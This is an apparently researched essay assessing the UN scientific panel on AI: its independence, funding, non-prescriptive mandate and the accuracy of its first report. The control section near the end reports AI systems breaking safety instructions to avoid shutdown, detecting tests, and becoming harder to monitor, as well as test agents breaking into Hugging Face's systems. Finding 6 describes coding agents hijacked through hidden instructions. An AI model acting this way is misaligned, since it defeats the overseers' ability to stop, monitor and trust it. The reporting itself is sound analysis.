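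Governments still have a good deal of influence. Guterres had to consider their nominees, and the Assembly voted on his list. They can also end the panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the full text of resolution 79/325, lets the Assembly decide during the session that opens in September 2027 whether to continue the panel's mandate. The first full annual report is due a few months before that, and the members know that if it angers many governments, those governments will soon have a chance to respond.

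Some members also work for their own states. Qinghua Lu is at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Jian Wang directs Zhejiang Lab, which a Chinese provincial government helped to found. Andrei Neznamov works for Sberbank, which is just over half owned by the Russian state. Digital Watch reported that in February Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest about one expert, presumably Neznamov, since he is the only Russian on the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their governments must not instruct them as they would diplomats, but members could still worry about their jobs.

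The United States raised a broader objection. Its representative said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The panel has no authority over AI, and its sign-off rule prevents a few members from blocking or imposing a finding, though they can still bargain over the wording.

### Spain as host

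The Madrid meeting is a useful test of the panel's independence because Spain's government hosted it and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez opened it by accusing American companies of "silent colonialism."

Ressa gave the Assembly a way to judge such cases by distinguishing interest from interference. She said governments, companies and civil society all have "enormous stakes" in AI, and that it is healthy for them to watch the panel closely. Her test for interference was that the findings "must remain the independent scientific judgment" of the members.

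Only the members can apply that test, since nobody else knows how they reached their judgement. Outsiders have to look for visible signs of interference, such as the host sitting in on closed sessions, reading drafts, choosing the topics or attaching conditions to its hospitality. There is no public evidence that Spain did any of this. Sánchez made his case in public before the experts met in private, and anyone can compare his speech with what they published.

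The panel did publish a finding close to Sánchez's premise, that only a handful of actors have trained the most advanced models. But there was already plenty of evidence for this, and both co-chairs had warned about concentrated power long before April, so the panel would probably have reached the same finding in Geneva. It also gave China's share of the largest AI supercomputers, which Sánchez had left out.

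The meeting did more harm to the appearance of independence. The US government already considered the panel an overreach, and the first in-person meeting began with Prime Minister Sánchez attacking American companies. Host politicians often open UN meetings, so the members could hardly have asked him to stay away. But they could vary their hosts, and a government that wants less regulation would be a good choice for one of the next meetings.

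### Members who work for technology companies

Governments disagreed about their own influence over the panel, but Oweke writes that they widely agreed on protecting it from big technology companies. Those companies also had input into the negotiations through CCIA (2025), an association of internet and technology companies, and ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, which both commented on the zero draft.

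Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. He doesn't name them, but judging by the United Nations membership list, they are probably Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford. They are listed under France, Germany, Ethiopia and Italy, so the limit of two members per nationality doesn't restrict how many members work for American companies. The limit of two per affiliation applies to each company separately, so it doesn't cap their combined number.

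Many more members have a commercial interest in AI. Besides Neznamov at Sberbank, at least five have founded or run companies: Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI) and Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions). Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but has since moved to Zhejiang Lab.

The main argument for including industry scientists is that companies build the most advanced systems and publish only part of what they know about them. Someone who works on these systems can often tell when a published result is out of date or a claim is mostly marketing, even if a contract forbids them to explain why. Excluding everyone in industry would also rule out a large share of the field's best researchers. The IPCC set a precedent by including authors from oil companies, among them ExxonMobil.

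On the other side, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology differs from most other global scientific problems because the companies that might face regulation generate and control the data. They also fund much of the research. Oweke adds that some of the four members' employers "have been accused of suppressing unfavorable research by their employees". A member in that position could, without lying, ask for more evidence whenever a finding might hurt the employer. In a group that seeks consensus, these requests could soften the text without anyone being sure of the motive.

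The point about data and funding applies beyond these four people. The panel summarises existing research, so any bias in that research can reach its reports even if every member is a university professor. Removing the four would not fix this and could make it worse, since they may know what their companies' papers leave out.

The EU chose a stricter rule for the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. It looked for experts independent of companies that provide AI systems, according to CADE's *EU seeks experts for new scientific panel to oversee AI Act implementation*. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed the panel. The panel can issue formal alerts about systemic risks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. A Google employee on that panel could end up judging Google or one of its competitors. The UN panel reviews research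 and has no power over any company, so it can reasonably admit people from industry if it handles their conflicts of interest well.

There is a little evidence that the panel is independent of companies. All 40 members approved a report that says AI is concentrated in a few companies and that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Neither finding reflects well on Google or Meta. But without the drafts, nobody outside the panel can tell whether earlier versions were harsher.

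### Disclosure, confidentiality and access

Under resolution 79/325, members had to declare their conflicts of interest when they applied and must keep doing so throughout their term. The second revision of the text, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged disclosure. The UN's third revision made disclosure compulsory but dropped a phrase that covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts.

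The UN does not seem to have published any of the panel members' conflict-of-interest disclosures. The resolution does not require it to, although it does require donations to the panel to be public, "in the interest of full transparency". The resolution also does not specify who reviews the disclosures or what happens when a member has a conflict. The IPCC keeps its authors' disclosure forms confidential too, but it has a published policy and a committee that rules on cases. The panel does not seem to have published such a policy.

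Savarese's case shows why this matters. He specialises in AI agents, which Salesforce sells, and the panel's report has a section on them. He may be one of the members best qualified to write that section, but he also has an obvious interest in its content. A clear policy would state whether someone in his position may draft the section, may only comment on it, or must take no part in it. Nobody has said which rule applies or whether he worked on the section.

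Several governments pressed the co-chairs on the panel's independence on 19 June. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) called for safeguards to keep members' employers out of the panel's internal deliberations. It also asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest "in practice", since many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Pakistan wanted safeguards because large companies play such a big part in AI research and infrastructure. Uganda said the panel must not be swayed by "competing national or commercial monopolies". France called complete independence an absolute prerequisite and urged the members not to be afraid to sound the alarm.

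Ressa answered the EU by listing safeguards: continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for the people who support the members, and "strict limits on who can access our meetings and our documents". She said that members who are worried about undue influence raise it within the panel. She later told Pakistan that the panel's independence also depends on its balanced membership, members serving as individuals, collective drafting and continued contact with every region.

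This partly answers the EU, since an employer should not see drafts or attend meetings. But Ressa did not explain how the panel would find out if a member showed a draft to a manager. She also did not say whether anyone had declared a conflict of interest or stepped aside from a topic, and Bengio did not address the question.

Collective drafting is probably the best of these protections. Drafts and meetings are open to every member, so anyone who kept weakening sentences about their employer would do so in front of colleagues, including Ressa, who has spent years criticising technology companies.

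Confidentiality lets members disagree with their governments or employers without fear of exposure, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the panel's independence. Publishing members' disclosures would help outsiders check it without adding much to that fear, because the disclosures cover what members own and whom they work for, not what they say in meetings.

### The UN secretariat

According to Oweke, governments wanted to protect the panel from the UN as well. Several UN bodies work on digital policy, often with clashing mandates, and they compete for shrinking donor funding. He says they lobby governments for bigger mandates and sometimes give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. A panel that found a need for more UN work on AI would be useful to all of them.

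Governments wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics, and they didn't want to leave the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The zero draft had named ODET, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO as sources of support, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The final resolution named none of them and referred instead to the resources of the whole UN system, including its working group on AI.

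This seems to have changed little, because ODET coordinates the secretariat and the other two bodies supply staff. The United Nations FAQ says the secretariat may go beyond logistics and provide "other substantive support" if the panel asks for it. But the panel's findings still don't need UN approval, and the resolution bars UN employees from membership.

The ITU, ODET and UNESCO had more influence over who joined the panel. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that they had reviewed the candidates, and he called this an "independent review". But all three belong to the UN system, and they also staff the secretariat. The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members. The complaint has some basis, since the UN has published the criteria but not how the reviewers applied them.

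Governments share the blame for this. In February 2025, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed an open process under a selection committee. The G77 "strongly" rejected the committee because it wanted member states to elect the bureau. The May draft included a version of the committee, but it was later removed, which left the selection to Guterres and his officials.

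There is no evidence that the secretariat has steered the panel's findings. But part-time experts rely heavily on whoever organises their meetings and circulates their papers, so it matters that Britain's question about how members and non-members shared the drafting remains unanswered.

### Who pays

The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own. It told Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources", at a time when the UN was cutting staff and spending. It also invited donations from states, companies, banks and foundations. A technology company could therefore help fund the panel, as long as the donation was public.

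The UN does not seem to have published a budget or a list of donors for the panel, and it is unclear who paid for the members' travel to Madrid. Spain's €3 million went to the Valencia branch of ODET, the office that supports the panel, and not to the panel itself. Still, a government with strong views on AI is helping to fund that office.

Neither the resolution nor the FAQ states whether members receive a salary or fee. Experts who serve the UN in a personal capacity often get travel expenses but no salary, and that is probably the arrangement here. If so, members' employers are in effect paying for the two or three meetings a week that Bengio described. Salesforce can presumably spare its chief scientist more easily than Makerere University in Uganda can spare Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who lectures there and runs its AI centre. Unpaid work could therefore favour members with rich employers,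 an advantage that would not appear in a list of cash donations.

A small fixed budget from the UN's membership dues would be the safest way to pay for the further meetings Bengio wants, because all countries would share the cost and no single donor would have much influence. But the United States, which owes the largest share of those dues, voted against appointing the panel's members. For now, the panel will probably have to rely on countries that volunteer, such as Spain.

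## Evidence without recommendations

The General Assembly told the panel to write "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports. Governments kept that phrase, which nobody defined, through the final drafts of resolution 79/325, and the United Nations added "evidence-based" to the same sentence in its draft of 24 June 2025. A year later, several of the governments that had agreed to the phrase asked the panel for recommendations.

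### One finding in three forms

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results the companies choose to share. A writer could put this finding to a government in three ways:

| Form | Wording | Does the mandate allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. | Yes |
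| Conditional | If a state wants assurance that does not depend on companies' goodwill, the evidence favours independent testing. | Probably |
| Recommendation | States should require independent testing before a model's release. | No |

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) does not explain "non-prescriptive", so reading it to allow conditional statements, which describe what a goal would require without recommending the goal, is an interpretation. But a report of bare facts would be of little use to a minister, and the United Nations FAQ says the reports should "inform rather than dictate policy choices". The IPCC, which also may not prescribe policy, relies on conditional statements. Its 2018 special report found that carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, but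 it left governments to decide whether to pursue that limit.

A conditional statement can still push a reader towards a policy. The writer chooses the goal and can leave out the drawbacks, which for independent testing might include delays and the exposure of trade secrets. If nearly everyone shares the goal, as with preventing mass deaths, the sentence works as a recommendation despite the "if".

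Lack of evidence is probably a bigger obstacle for the panel than its mandate, which does not allow it to make recommendations. The panel needs studies of how well Y works before it can write that "the evidence favours Y". It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and concluded that the evidence of their effectiveness "remains thin".

Some sentences in the preliminary report still argue for or against policies. After describing chatbots that encouraged suicidal users, the panel writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". Those cases are evidence of harm, but they don't show that legal incentives would reduce it. The panel also objects that banning generative AI for all minors would block useful educational and medical applications and "will not protect adults". Governments should know about the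 lost applications. It is true that the ban wouldn't protect adults, but that is an odd objection to a measure meant for children. Careful editing could have fixed both sentences.

### What governments asked for on 19 June

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", according to the United Nations transcript of the co-chairs' briefing. China wanted practical recommendations, Kenya looked forward to receiving them, and the Philippines asked for specific ones for developing countries. But India warned the panel against "policy prescription", and Switzerland said drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role.

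Some countries took both sides. India aligned itself with the G77 statement, which requested recommendations, then warned against prescription in the same short speech. Russia insisted on a politically neutral report that kept to the mandate, then asked what steps "should be taken" to ensure human oversight of AI. Some delegates may have used "recommendation" loosely, to mean examples of what has worked elsewhere. China, for instance, also asked for best practices in international cooperation.

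Developing countries have particular reason to want advice. The panel cites UN figures that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A ministry needs its own AI specialists to turn a finding about safety tests into a rule. The ban on prescription therefore disadvantages poorer countries the most, although recommendations written for every country at once might be too general to help them. Recommendations might also be unwelcome, since the Arab Group stressed that states have a sovereign right to set their own AI policies.

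The EU and the UK accepted the ban but asked how the panel would stay within its mandate when telling governments that its findings pointed to a clear need for action.

### Bengio's answer

Bengio told the Assembly that the panel does not produce recommendations. Governments bring their values and choices to the Global Dialogue, he said, and if the panel did this too, it would be "very quickly politicized" and would struggle to stick to the facts. At the launch on 1 July, according to UN Transcripts, he added that truth and preferences are different kinds of things and that when they mix, "the truth gets distorted". He gave the example of the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries.

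The IPCC example supports keeping governments out of the drafting, as the panel does, rather than avoiding recommendations. The IPCC already makes no policy recommendations, and the wrangling happens because governments approve its summaries line by line. Bengio's worry is still plausible, because a government that disliked a recommendation would have a motive to attack the evidence behind it. But avoiding recommendations has not kept politics away from the panel, since the United States voted against appointing its members before they had written anything.

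At the launch, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio repeated his answer. Ressa conceded that making no recommendations "may sound like a cop-out", but said it made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

Bengio replied briefly to the EU that the members had kept this line in mind throughout their work, but he did not describe a way to signal urgency. Britain's Met Office does this with coloured weather warnings, setting the colour by combining how likely the weather is with how much damage it could do. The panel could rate risks in a similar way and add how soon each might arrive and whether the damage would be reversible. This would not fully separate evidence from recommendations, since the Met Office also uses red warnings to tell people to take action.

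### The co-chairs' own appeals

At the meeting where Bengio ruled out recommendations, both he and his co-chair, Ressa, urged governments to act. Bengio said the urgency to act now could not be overstated. Ressa said "the window to act is open", and that the panel was asking governments to use it. She later told them that recommending policies was "your job", but a few sentences later said "so we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". The words "we recommend" were probably a slip of the tongue.

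A call to act leaves governments free to choose the measure but rules out waiting, which some may prefer. At the launch, Ressa was more specific, saying governments should regulate "the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself" rather than police individual pieces of content. This is a recommendation in the ordinary sense, and she was presenting a claim from the report, where the panel calls this the most urgent change required in governance.

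Bengio was more careful. When a journalist asked what would improve the evidence, he replied, "Oh, you're asking for a recommendation". He then answered in something close to the conditional form, saying that more investment in independent research would help governments find out what is going on.

Guterres introduced the report at the same event and told governments "Do not wait", according to the official text (United Nations, 2026). As Secretary-General he may give political advice, but someone watching the launch could easily have mistaken his advice for the panel's. He left before the co-chairs spoke, out of respect for the panel's independence.

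### The evidence dilemma

The co-chairs' sense of urgency comes from a problem the panel calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel cites Bengio's International AI Safety Report for the idea. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described an older version, in which a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects and hardest once they are clear.

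The speed of AI progress makes the delay worse. The panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Suppose a study takes 18 months from the first data to publication. By then, the newest systems could complete tasks between 6 and 23 times as long as the tested systems could. The study's results might be correct but describe systems that few people still use.

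Chatbots used for therapy and companionship illustrate the dilemma. The panel reports that they reach at least 24% of American adults, "well ahead of safety evidence". Studies have found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and some families have sued over suicides. A government that waits for long-term studies leaves millions of people exposed to these risks. But the panel also found that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term, and a government that acts now has to guess how many people they help.

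### Acting before the evidence is in

Bengio told the Assembly that governments have to accept this gap and will sometimes get things wrong, either by taking precautions against dangers that never arrive or by ignoring, for lack of evidence, a danger that turns out to be real. He said risk management offers a rational way to choose, based on the stakes. Some risks have very high stakes and others are more manageable, and "that should guide the decisions".

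High stakes can justify a precaution against an unlikely event. Suppose an AI accident would cost $500 billion, and a $2 billion safety rule would halve the chance of it. If the chance is 2%, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 billion = $5 billion, so it is worth having. If the chance is 0.2%, the rule prevents an expected loss of only $0.5 billion and is not worth the cost. The break-even chance is 0.8%.

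But suppose researchers can only say that the chance is between 0.2% and 2%. A government that guards against the worst case would adopt the rule. One that uses the midpoint, 1.1%, would also adopt it, though by a narrow margin. One that wants strong evidence before it restricts a business would wait. All three could accept the same research, and further study of AI would not show which has the right attitude to risk.

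That attitude is a preference and not a truth, by Bengio's own distinction. The panel can estimate how likely a harm is, how severe it would be and whether it could be reversed, and it can work out what each approach would imply. But when Bengio says that stakes "should" guide decisions, he is recommending a way of deciding. The recommendation is mild, since hardly any government would say that stakes are irrelevant, and he acknowledged that this was where the policy discussion begins. It would matter more if the panel said how much weight a small chance of catastrophe deserves, because that can decide the policy.

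A short passage in the preliminary report, "Acting under uncertainty", goes further than Bengio did. It states that most of the instruments governments need already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. This assumes that governments should apply them, and it is hard to reconcile with the panel's admission that there is little evidence the instruments work.

### The cost of acting too early

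South Korea's delegate told the co-chairs that AI governance must be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", and should neither stifle innovation nor wait for harm to happen. Acting early can also do considerable harm, and the people harmed may never know. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. If regulators had required several more years of trials before allowing such systems, some patients would have lost their sight, and nobody would have blamed the regulators.

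Early rules can also be based on the wrong measure. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since EU governments agreed on that threshold, developers have made large gains by letting models compute for longer while they answer, which the threshold does not measure. The European Commission can update the number, but many laws are harder to change. Limits on open-weight models might prevent some misuse, but they would also make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies that can cut off access.

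Bengio's argument can accommodate these downsides, because they belong in the same calculation. But besides high stakes, a government needs some reason to think the measure would work and some idea of what it would lose by adopting it.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) propose narrowing the gap by making policy that helps produce scientific evidence as well as drawing on it. For instance, a government could require companies to report serious incidents or give independent researchers access to their models. Such rules are usually cheaper than bans and would still be useful if the feared harm never came. They would do less against a sudden disaster, which might happen before any incident had been reported.

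### The limit to non-military AI

The preamble of resolution 79/325 also limits the panel to "the non-military domain", and Russia's delegate reminded the co-chairs of this on 19 June. The preliminary report therefore leaves out lethal autonomous weapons, which governments discuss separately under a treaty on conventional weapons.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify as military or non-military. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel had left out issues that are "really about military application" but had covered AI-assisted attacks by criminals and terrorists. That distinction depends on who carries out an attack, although the technical evidence is the same for all of them. One of the panel's examples is an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would let an attacker crash a machine remotely by sending it two malformed packets.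 Either a criminal attacking a hospital or an army attacking an enemy's supply network could use it.

The panel sensibly reports what the models can do and leaves out how armed forces might use them. But it is often unclear who is behind an attack. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The attackers demanded money, as criminals do, but the American and British governments blamed North Korea. The ransomware also used a tool that hackers had reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department.

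If AI helped someone repeat that attack, the panel could assess the harm to patients and how much skill the attacker needed. It probably could not examine whether military agencies should keep secret the flaws they find, even though criminals may also discover them.

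## What the panel published after Madrid

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ten weeks after the Madrid meeting opened. The report has 58 numbered pages, and its 386 references fill nine of them. By late November, the panel had also published two thematic briefs, one about AI agents that broke into another company's systems and the other about what countries need to benefit from AI.

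On its web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the report's central warning is that safeguards are failing to keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The full text is less gloomy, with a good deal about clinics, farms and schools where AI already helps. Most of the numbers are sound, but the executive summary misstates several of them, and the source cited for the most alarming finding is surprisingly weak.

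### Eight findings

The second part of the report makes eight general claims about AI, which in plainer words are:

1. AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
2. Very few organisations have trained the most advanced models. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so they also make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.
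3. AI serves some places and languages much better than others. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers build and test models for a small fraction of them.
4. A country can have access to AI and still have no say in it. If it relies on foreign models and cloud services, other people choose the safeguards.
5. AI helps where people are ready to use it. Eye screening in India saved patients' sight because a network of clinics was already there to treat them.
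6. AI agents need a different kind of oversight from chatbots. Researchers hijacked popular coding agents in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read.
7. AI can weaken people's shared sense of what is true. In experiments, false claims from chatbots persuaded people as well as true ones did.
8. AI is changing human rights, including children's. It makes mass surveillance easier, for example, and it has given abusers new tools.

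### Checking the numbers

The panel's members collected and judged other people's research, and some of their figures come straight from companies. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, therefore went too far when he called its findings "independently verified" in a press release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

One of these is the figure of over a billion weekly users of conversational AI, which UN News (2026) repeated. The panel's source is a message that OpenAI published with a $110 billion funding round in February, when it had an obvious reason to report a large number. OpenAI reported nearly a billion users for ChatGPT alone, and several competitors report hundreds of millions each. Many people use more than one chatbot, so adding these totals would count them more than once. The panel admits in a footnote that no company publishes a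 combined figure. "Over a billion" is therefore an inference, though probably a correct one.

The panel also writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. It cites a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, so the figure describes only Google.

The summary also misreports other findings from the body of the report. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body, the figure is roughly 60%, covers only the United States, and compares 2018 with 1940, which matches the period in the title of the study by Autor and colleagues that the panel cites. The summary also credits automated chemistry laboratories with a more than tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery". The body says they produced more than ten times as much data, which doesn't mean that anyone found new materials ten times as fast.

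At least one of the panel's mistakes is an understatement. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month and fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of AI. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, which would be an 11-fold rise, but the actual rise was between 14-fold and 21-fold.

### What later events have overtaken

METR, a research group that tests AI models, is the source of the finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and estimates how long a task the system can complete with a 50% success rate. The panel's chart shows this length doubling every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months since October 2024.

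In November, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. The panel expected agents to "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Public models now reach tasks of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, but they fail half the time at that length, which is too often for most jobs.

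The test scores are also out of date. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, leaving little room for improvement. AI has since been used on problems that nobody had solved. In September, OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

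The estimate of the employment gap for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has also risen, from 15% to 19%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their figure in August in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026).

The panel warned that AI agents could run influence campaigns continuously and on an unprecedented scale, but some of the new evidence is more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a version of such a campaign with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Hidden, gradual persuasion may therefore be much less powerful than open persuasion.

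### Languages and children

The panel's best example of unequal language coverage is Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Nigatu and colleagues (2025) examined machine translation for health care in such languages. In one case, software translated "smallpox" as "syphilis". In another, a patient who had received intravenous antibiotics got a translation with "insecticides" in place of "antibiotics".

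Safeguards are also weaker in these languages, with models producing unsafe answers more readily than in English. The panel found no sign that the performance gap is narrowing. It also cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages already have enough online speakers, data and institutions for developers to include them properly. Anna Korhonen, a panel member, co-wrote the study behind that estimate and is named in the reference. Experts often cite their own work in assessments like this.

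The panel published the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but its web page at first offered the full report only in English and French.

The panel's largest figure on children comes from UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, which estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The panel also states that AI-generated sexual abuse material is "increasing exponentially", but it gives a count only for 2025, when the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 images and videos. One year's count can't show growth. The charity had better evidence, since it found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and more than 3,400 in 2025.

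The panel's evidence on deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits and from a mother's testimony to the US Senate about her 14-year-old son. These cases are a good reason to investigate, but they are allegations and don't show how often chatbots contribute to a death.

### Where AI already helps

Most of the benefits the report describes come from AI built for a single purpose. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. The panel also cites a large randomised trial in Sweden in which radiologists used AI to read mammograms. It argues that single-purpose systems are easier to govern in medicine than general chatbots because they fit existing rules for medical devices.

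In farming, forecasts from weather data and satellite images let aid agencies send families cash before a harvest fails. The panel reports that in 12 countries, this kind of early aid led households to eat a more varied diet and skip fewer meals. Most of the improvement presumably came from the cash, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed.

The report's most detailed case is an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a chatbot tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without it, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the students without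 AI. The panel presents this under a heading about AI tutoring "for durable learning", but the tutor did not improve what students could do on their own.

Newer trials have had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to an AI tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37.

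In a health example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says an assistant in "a national digital health application" was 93% accurate at assessing patients, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". The panel names neither the product nor the country. It cites a magazine article about an assistant from Sber Health, which belongs to the same group as Sberbank, the employer of panel member Andrei Neznamov. There is no evidence that he added the example, and the assistant may be as good as claimed. But the panel should have named the product and found a stronger source, or left the example out.

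### A definition without people

Two weeks after the launch, Eryk Salvaggio criticised the panel's definition of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). He argues that the definition leaves out the people who design and train AI, and that governments which rely on the report will leave them out of their policies too. He traces the change through earlier definitions by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the EU.

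| Definition | Where objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Objectives are "human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit" | Systems "vary" in their autonomy |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems produce outputs with "varying degrees of autonomy" |

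The panel adds that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and that modern ones all "learn from experience represented by data". Salvaggio thinks this treats software too much like a person.

He is right about the wording. The panel dropped any mention of objectives, and so any suggestion that somebody chose them. Its next sentence mentions people only as the source of the texts and images that models learn from. The OECD was more careful when it removed "human-defined", explaining in a 2024 memorandum that it is always possible to trace a system's objectives back to a human who began its development.

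But a definition of AI doesn't have to settle who is responsible for it. The definition in the EU's AI Act, like the panel's, doesn't mention developers. The Act defines a "provider" separately and gives that provider most of the legal duties. The panel's definition has no legal force, and the rest of the report has plenty about companies. It describes how they write their own safety tests, and it treats AI's persuasive power as something they engineer. Salvaggio quotes a sentence from the report that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, but he thinks the rest of the report undermines it. That criticism is too harsh on at least four of the report's sections.

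His complaint fits the panel's account of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, much better. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate flattery highly. The panel mentions this preference but leaves out that companies chose to train on it. It writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" in order to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment, which makes the flattery sound like the chatbot's own plan.

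If a government copied the definition into law, the words "perceive, learn and act" might also exclude expert systems, which apply rules that specialists wrote down and may never learn anything. Such a system could decide who receives a benefit, and the EU's wording can cover it.

Salvaggio also objects to Bengio's emphasis on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. He argues that frightening warnings give the companies free advertising by making their products look powerful. That may sometimes be so, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true. The warnings can also be bad for business. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in that the panel's first brief examines, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

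Tucker and colleagues' objection to the prominence of catastrophic risk is more measured. It is fair for the executive summary, which spends a whole paragraph on catastrophic outcomes, but the body of the report hardly uses the word "catastrophic" and gives far more space to languages, jobs, children and misinformation.

### Control and the first thematic brief

The panel found that there are no reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous AI systems, and it cites *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, as support. They asked whether designers could give an idealised agent goals that would let people switch it off, without giving it a reason to resist or to press the switch itself. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements. The problem is still important, but a theoretical paper published seven years before ChatGPT can't show which methods work in 2026.

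Other parts of the report have better evidence. The panel cites research showing that models can often detect when they are being tested, and laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also saw some promise in reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, provided the reasoning is honest and legible. That approach now looks less promising, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

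In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The panel made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It released an unedited version on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. This was about two months after the break-in, which is very fast for a scientific assessment.

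*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release for the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said three conditions that could lead to loss of control had now come together outside a laboratory: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it.

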